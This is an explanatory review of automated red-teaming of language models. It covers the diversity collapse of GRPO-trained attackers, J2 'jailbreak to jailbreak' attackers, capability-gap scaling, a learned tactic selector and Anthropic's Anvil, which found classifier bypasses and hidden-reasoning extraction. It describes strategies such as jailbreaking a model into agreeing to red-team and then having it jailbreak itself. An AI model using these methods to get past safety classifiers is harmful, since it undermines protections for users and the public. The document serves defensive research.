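A difference in success of this size would overwhelm the KL penalty. With a difference of 0.13 and Tava's β of 0.005, the exact solution of the usual objective multiplies the odds of the more successful attack by exp(0.13/0.005), or about 200 billion. (This is only a rough guide, because GRPO rescales the rewards.)

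Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove that if the gap in reward between the best strategy and the next best is large enough compared with β, the optimal model puts nearly all its probability on the best one. In their experiments on mathematics, science and coding, GRPO-style training made the model increasingly unable to solve a problem in different ways.

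A weak penalty is probably not the whole explanation. Bullwinkel and colleagues used a β of 0.1, twenty times as high as Tava's, and their attacker still narrowed. Training can also favour one of two attacks that work equally well. In a simplified model, Sinha and colleagues show that the logarithm of the odds between two outcomes changes at the rate

p₁a₁ − p₂a₂

where p is an outcome's probability and a is its advantage. Suppose two attacks both have an advantage of 0.5, but the attacker writes the first 30% of the time and the second 10%. The rate is 0.15 − 0.05 = +0.10, so the more common attack pulls further ahead. Tava's data can't separate this effect from a real difference in success, because both make common, successful attacks more common.

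Tava also didn't measure whether an update makes particular earlier successes more probable. The indirect evidence is mixed. If reinforcement works as expected, a tactic that is overrepresented among successes should become more common in the next iteration. The correlation between the two was 0.65, 0.49 and 0.30 in the new runs, but only 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01 in the three earlier ones.

### How one opening phrase spreads

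Tava tracked the most common opening at each iteration, meaning the first four words shared by the most attacks. With the learning defender, this opening appeared in 7% to 16% of training attacks over iterations 7 to 11, and in 83% to 88% over iterations 21 to 24. The final share was similar with the frozen defender and somewhat lower at half the learning rate. The attacker used the same opening for very different requests.

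In the run with the learning defender, attacks with the common opening succeeded 35% of the time over iterations 7 to 12, compared with 21% for the others. Even this moderate difference can compound quickly. If each new set of attacks had the same mix as the previous set's successes, the odds that an attack had the opening would grow by a factor of 35/21, or about 1.67, each iteration. An opening used in 10% of attacks would be used in 87% after eight iterations.

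GRPO doesn't copy successes in exactly this way, and the most common opening may change between iterations. But the actual rise was about that fast, from at most 16% at iteration 11 to at least 83% at iteration 21.

Once the opening was dominant, training mostly discouraged the alternatives. Attacks with the common opening had a positive average advantage over iterations 9 to 14. From iteration 17, their average advantage was close to zero, while attacks without the opening averaged between −0.12 and −0.18 over the next few iterations. Each attack is compared with its group, so when nearly all the attacks open the same way, they largely determine the group's average and stay close to it, while the exceptions can fall further from it. The alternatives still succeeded 52% of the time over iterations 19 to 24, compared with 62% for the common opening, so a developer would have wanted to keep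 seeing them.

The phrase itself may not cause any of the successes. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, study how training spreads features that the reward doesn't target. For any fixed feature of a text, they show that

change in average level = covariance of the feature with the update's weights

where each weight is the text's new probability divided by its old one. A phrase that merely tends to accompany a successful tactic therefore spreads along with it.

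They tested this by training a small Qwen model with GRPO on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, rewarding only correct answers. When at least half the suggestions in training were right, the model followed almost every wrong one in later tests. Tava's common opening could have spread in the same way. If so, a target that learned to refuse the phrase might remain just as vulnerable to the tactic behind it.

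### Why word overlap showed no decline

Before training, the embedding distance between two attacks on the same request averaged 0.211. By iteration 24, it had fallen to 0.109 with the learning defender, 0.108 with the frozen one and 0.151 at half the learning rate. Attacks on different requests also converged. With the learning defender, they ended up 0.136 apart, closer than attacks on the same request had been before training.

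The attacks' wording showed no such change. Tava compared the sets of three-word sequences in each pair of attacks using Jaccard distance, the share of the pair's distinct sequences that appear in only one of the two attacks. The average distance was 0.95 at the first iteration and stayed within 4% of that value in every run.

This measure was already close to its maximum of 1, and a shared opening hardly affects it. An attack of 60 words contains 58 three-word sequences, and a shared four-word opening accounts for only two of them. If two such attacks share no other sequences, their distance is 1 − 2/114, or 0.98, even if they follow the same plan.

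Embeddings detect this kind of similarity better, but they reflect length as well as tactics. Correcting for length raised retention at iteration 24 from 0.552 to 0.68 with the learning defender, from 0.519 to 0.57 with the frozen one, and from 0.705 to 0.84 at half the learning rate. Length therefore accounts for about half of the apparent loss in the run at half the learning rate.

Counting tactics can also miss the narrowing. In one of the earlier runs, the mix of tactics became more even during training, but attacks that used the same tactic on the same request became more alike, with the average distance between them falling from 0.208 to 0.130. Tava used only one embedding model, so it is uncertain how much of this loss of variety another model would detect.

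### Tests that could settle the cause

Tava's results best fit the explanation that some attacks reliably succeed more often and a reward for success alone keeps making them more common. But this explanation rests on associations, and neither experiment changed the reward. Each condition had only one run, all runs used the same seed, and one judge scored every attack. Tava had planned only the main comparisons up to iteration 12, so the later results and the analyses of successful attacks and openings are exploratory.

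Some useful tests would not need another training run. A second automated judge or human raters could rescore the stored replies to show whether the advantage of resembling earlier successes comes from bias in the HarmBench classifier. Sending the same attacks to another model would show whether the advantage comes from a weakness specific to Phi-4-mini.

The most direct test would be to add a reward for variety and see whether retention rises while success stays the same. Bullwinkel and colleagues rewarded randomness in the first few tokens of each attack, which raised the average embedding distance only from 0.30 to 0.34 and lowered the success rate from 84% to 73%. They read the attacks and found that the attacker had mostly changed the surface framing.

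GRPO's comparison within the group can also cancel a variety reward. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) describes a case with two attacks per group, where the bonus is the distance between them. Both attacks get the same bonus, so subtracting the group's average removes it. With 16 attacks, an unusual one can earn a larger bonus than the others, but dividing by the standard deviation then changes how much that bonus counts.

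## Attackers whose weights are not trained: J2, a learned selector and Anvil

An attacker whose weights never change can't narrow in the way Tava measured, because no update makes its early successes more likely. It also saves the developer a training run. When PAIR appeared in 2023, prompted attackers did so poorly against well-defended targets that training was clearly appealing. Models have since become far more capable, and some can plan an attack, read the reply and change their approach with no special training. Whether training an attacker is still worthwhile depends on how well these models can attack without it.

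### J2, a jailbroken attacker

The most capable models have usually had safety training, so they tend to refuse to write attacks. In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI had a person jailbreak the attacker first. Once the model agrees to act as a red teamer, it attacks other models over several turns and learns in context from its failures. The team calls such a model a J2 attacker.

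The two best J2 attackers were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an ASR of 93.0% against GPT-4o on HarmBench, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with 91.0%. Jailbreak-R1, a trained attacker with 7 billion weights, scored 62% on the same target and benchmark. The comparison is loose because J2 holds a conversation with the target, while Jailbreak-R1 sends single messages. But it does show that a strong model can attack effectively without having its weights trained for the task.

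A J2 attacker can also attack the model it is built on, which Scale AI describes as an overlooked weakness. Jailbreaking a model separately for every harmful request is hard, but an adversary can focus on getting it to agree to red teaming, then have it do the remaining jailbreaking. Scale AI published its method but kept the prompts private.

J2's success seems to conflict with Bullwinkel and colleagues' finding that removing a model's refusals did not make it a better attacker. But their attacker was Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller model. A likely explanation is that a strong model already knows enough about persuasion to attack well once it is willing, while a small one still has to learn how.

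### The gap in ability between attacker and target

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured how much the attacker's ability matters. They first fine-tuned the attackers on about 1,500 harmful examples to stop them refusing, which changed their weights but didn't teach them to write jailbreaks. They then tested more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets on 50 HarmBench requests, using PAIR and three other prompted attacks. For each pair they kept the score of the best attack, with up to 25 tries per request.

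An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. For a given target, success depended on the gap between the two models' scores:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

Here logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)), and the two constants are the median values the team uses for forecasting. For an attacker that scores 62%, about as high as the strongest one in the study, the formula gives an ASR of 68% against a target that scores 40%, 31% against one that scores 62%, and 9% against one that scores 80%.

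Panfilov and colleagues fitted a separate curve to the Qwen2.5 models, and it closely predicted the results on newer commercial models from Google and OpenAI. Four early Llama models were much harder to attack than expected from their scores, which the team attributes to heavy safety training. More capable targets are often newer and may have had better safety training, so the gap in ability probably isn't the only cause of the trend.

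A model's general ability also predicts its attacking ability only imperfectly. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, a 2025 paper, compared four reasoning models as attackers in conversations with a range of targets. DeepSeek-R1 drew a reply with the maximum harm score on 90% of the test items, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71%, and Qwen3, which has 235 billion weights, on only 13%. Claude 4 Sonnet was by far the most resistant target, giving such a reply on about 3% of items.

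Training could make a model good at attacking regardless of its general ability. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their formula would not account for a weak model that had learned to attack well, though they add that trained attackers often transfer poorly to newer targets. Bullwinkel and colleagues later produced such a model by training Qwen2.5-14B, presumably with little effect on its general knowledge.

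Unreliable judges do less harm to prompted attackers than to trained ones. Panfilov and colleagues found that changing the judge that guided PAIR hardly affected the share of requests on which it succeeded within 25 tries. A better judge only helped PAIR pick out its best attempt. In reinforcement learning, the judge's mistakes go into the attacker's weights, where the damage is harder to undo.

### A selector with 2,201 weights

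Instead of training the attacker, a developer can train a small program that decides what to ask the attacker for. Zymet, Luo and colleagues at the bank Capital One did this in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026). They used 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics from WildTeaming, the collection that Jailbreak-R1 also drew on. Pairing one request with one tactic gives about 670 million possible instructions. WildTeaming's own method picks pairs at random, so successful attacks don't affect which pairs it picks next.

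The selector is a neural network with 2,201 weights. In each trial, the program draws 500 random pairs of a request and a tactic, and turns each pair into 20 numbers, ten for the request and ten for the tactic. The network estimates how likely each pair is to succeed and how uncertain that estimate is. The program then draws a random score for each pair from a bell curve centered on the estimate, with the uncertainty as its spread, and picks the pair with the highest score. It can therefore pick a pair with a mediocre estimate if that estimate is very uncertain. Mixtral, whose weights never change, writes the attack, and Llama Guard 2 judges the target's reply. The network learns from that judgment, and the program never reuses a pair that has succeeded.

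Zymet and colleagues trained a cautious selector, which keeps exploring, and an aggressive one, which concentrates on what has worked. The table gives success rates over 10,000 trials.

| Target | Random pairs | Cautious selector | Aggressive selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

On Llama-3-70B, the aggressive selector's 4,500 successes came from only 1,052 different requests, or about four per request. Random pairing produced 876 successes from 864 requests. The cautious selector covered the most requests, 1,321, and its attacks were about as varied as those from random pairing, with an average embedding similarity of 0.27 compared with 0.26. The aggressive selector's attacks were less varied, with a similarity of 0.35, even though it used 2,933 tactics, far more than either of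 the others. It lost variety mostly by repeating requests, whereas trained rewriters tend to lose it by reusing the same ways of asking.

The selector can also raise its score by choosing requests on subjects where the target refuses less often, as Jailbreak-Zero's attacker can. This is useful to a developer looking for weak spots, but it means the table doesn't measure how well an attacker can get a particular request answered.

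The HarmBench test fixes the request, so the selector chooses only the tactic. The system succeeded on 100% of requests against Mistral-7B and 93.4% against Llama-3-70B, compared with 97.6% and 67.2% for AutoDAN-Turbo, the best rival. Each request got up to 150 tries, enough to reach 93.4% if each try had an independent 1.8% chance of success. Zymet and colleagues took the rivals' scores from an earlier paper and didn't include random choice of tactics in this comparison, so it is unclear how much the selector contributed to the scores.

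They also tested the trained selector on a new target without updating it, keeping the same attacker. The aggressive selector transferred better when it was trained on the harder target, Llama-3-70B. It then scored 55.5% on Mistral-7B, almost as high as the selector trained on Mistral-7B. The one trained on Mistral-7B scored 25.4% on Llama-3-70B, well below the 45.0% of a selector trained on Llama-3-70B but nearly three times the rate for random pairs.

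Each run of 10,000 trials against Llama-3-70B took 100 to 120 GPU hours, nearly all of it to run the three language models. That comes to about a minute and a half of GPU time per success for the aggressive selector, compared with roughly seven minutes for random pairing.

### Anvil

Anthropic's Anvil uses Claude as the attacker and relies mainly on the model's existing abilities. Several Claude sessions work on the same safeguard in parallel, and researchers can suggest starting tactics. Anthropic first released results in October 2026. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* reports that the company compared Anvil with the best entries in its bounty programmes, which invite outsiders to look for jailbreaks. The comparison covered eight challenges and three generations of the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. Anvil found a more severe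 jailbreak in 23 of the 24 combinations and an equally severe one in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty programmes had run for weeks or months.

The same eight challenges recur for each classifier, so these are not 24 separate tests, but the result is lopsided enough that the conclusion still holds. The work was hard for people, who in one bounty programme spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of the eight questions, according to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's fuller account in November.

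Anthropic also checked whether Anvil and the human testers had used the same tactics. Claude sorted samples of their attacks into 54 tactics, of which 30 were used by both, 18 only by people and six only by Anvil. Anvil was the stronger attacker, scoring higher on 21 of the 30 shared tactics, but people used 48 tactics in total and Anvil used 36. Some of this difference could come from sampling, and many people with different backgrounds may also try more kinds of attack than copies of one model do. Evidently, an attacker can miss whole approaches even when no training has narrowed its range.

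In the cybersecurity tests, the target had to carry out an attack in a simulated environment without setting off its safeguards. Anvil succeeded in all 24 combinations of task and model, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours to find the first weakness. Outside experts tried 22 of the combinations and reported 11 successes, but nine of those broke Anthropic's rules by using a less protected model for part of the work.

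A third set of tests measured whether an attacker could get a model to reveal its hidden reasoning. Anvil had its first substantial success after 435 requests, compared with about 102,200 for the human experts. A first success can come early by luck, so this 235-fold difference is not very reliable. A more reliable figure is that by 102,200 requests, Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks. The worst leaks that Anvil found were about as serious as the worst that the experts found.

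### What training still adds

None of these projects compares its attacker with a trained version of the same model. Training has helped where researchers have made that comparison, as with GPT-Red and a prompted GPT-5.5, though it helped NVIDIA's attacker much less on new kinds of goal. A developer therefore has to weigh the extra success against the cost of training and how long the attacker will stay useful.

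Prompting takes fewer queries to the target when there are only a few difficult tests. On its hardest cybersecurity benchmark, Anvil sent the target about 2,800 messages per task. RL-Hammer's training run sends at least 198,400 queries, as many as Anvil would use on about 70 such tasks. After training, RL-Hammer's small attacker can write each new attack in a single generation, while Anvil has to search again with a frontier model. The tasks are too different to calculate an exact break-even point, but training makes more sense for someone who needs thousands of attacks on the same target.

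Some developers can't use the strongest models as prompted attackers because the models refuse. When Anthropic left the attacking Claude's safeguards on, they blocked up to 97% of red-teaming sessions, most of them at the first message. Anthropic can switch these safeguards off for its own tests, but a company that only rents access to Claude can't. That company could instead use an open model with little safety training, as Zymet and colleagues did, or modify one so that it doesn't refuse. Such a model will often be less capable than the target, and Panfilov and colleagues found that prompted attacks fail in that case. The company can train the attacker to help make up for this gap.

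A prompted attacker adapts to a new target by reading its replies, and a developer can improve the attacker by swapping in a newer model. 智东西 reports that Anvil generally succeeded more often when it ran on a stronger Claude model. Trained attackers, including RL-Hammer's, have had uneven results on new targets. Reusing the same attack text on a new target is even less reliable. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025) describes 200 attacks that succeeded 81% of the time on the open model GPT-OSS, 66.5% on GPT-4 and 33% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

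Of the three methods, the selector is best suited to safety training, which needs many varied attacks that work. Its cautious version finds more successful attacks than random pairing with almost no loss of variety, and people can inspect and extend its list of tactics. But it can't invent tactics that aren't on the list. Zymet and colleagues also don't report training a target on its attacks, so there are no results to compare with the cross-attack tests in Active Attacks.

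Anthropic has used Anvil to improve classifiers. The share of stored attacks missed by the classifier that protects hidden reasoning fell from 31.5% to 0.4% over successive versions. Anvil could still get past the newer versions, but it needed about three times as many requests before half of its sessions succeeded (9,003 instead of 2,631 for Claude Opus 5.5). The classifier therefore looked much closer to finished when tested with stored attacks than with an attacker that could adapt. In real traffic, the success rate of attempts to extract reasoning fell from 18.6% to 8.1% on Claude Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero on Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic had made other improvements over the same period and does not credit Anvil with the whole decline.
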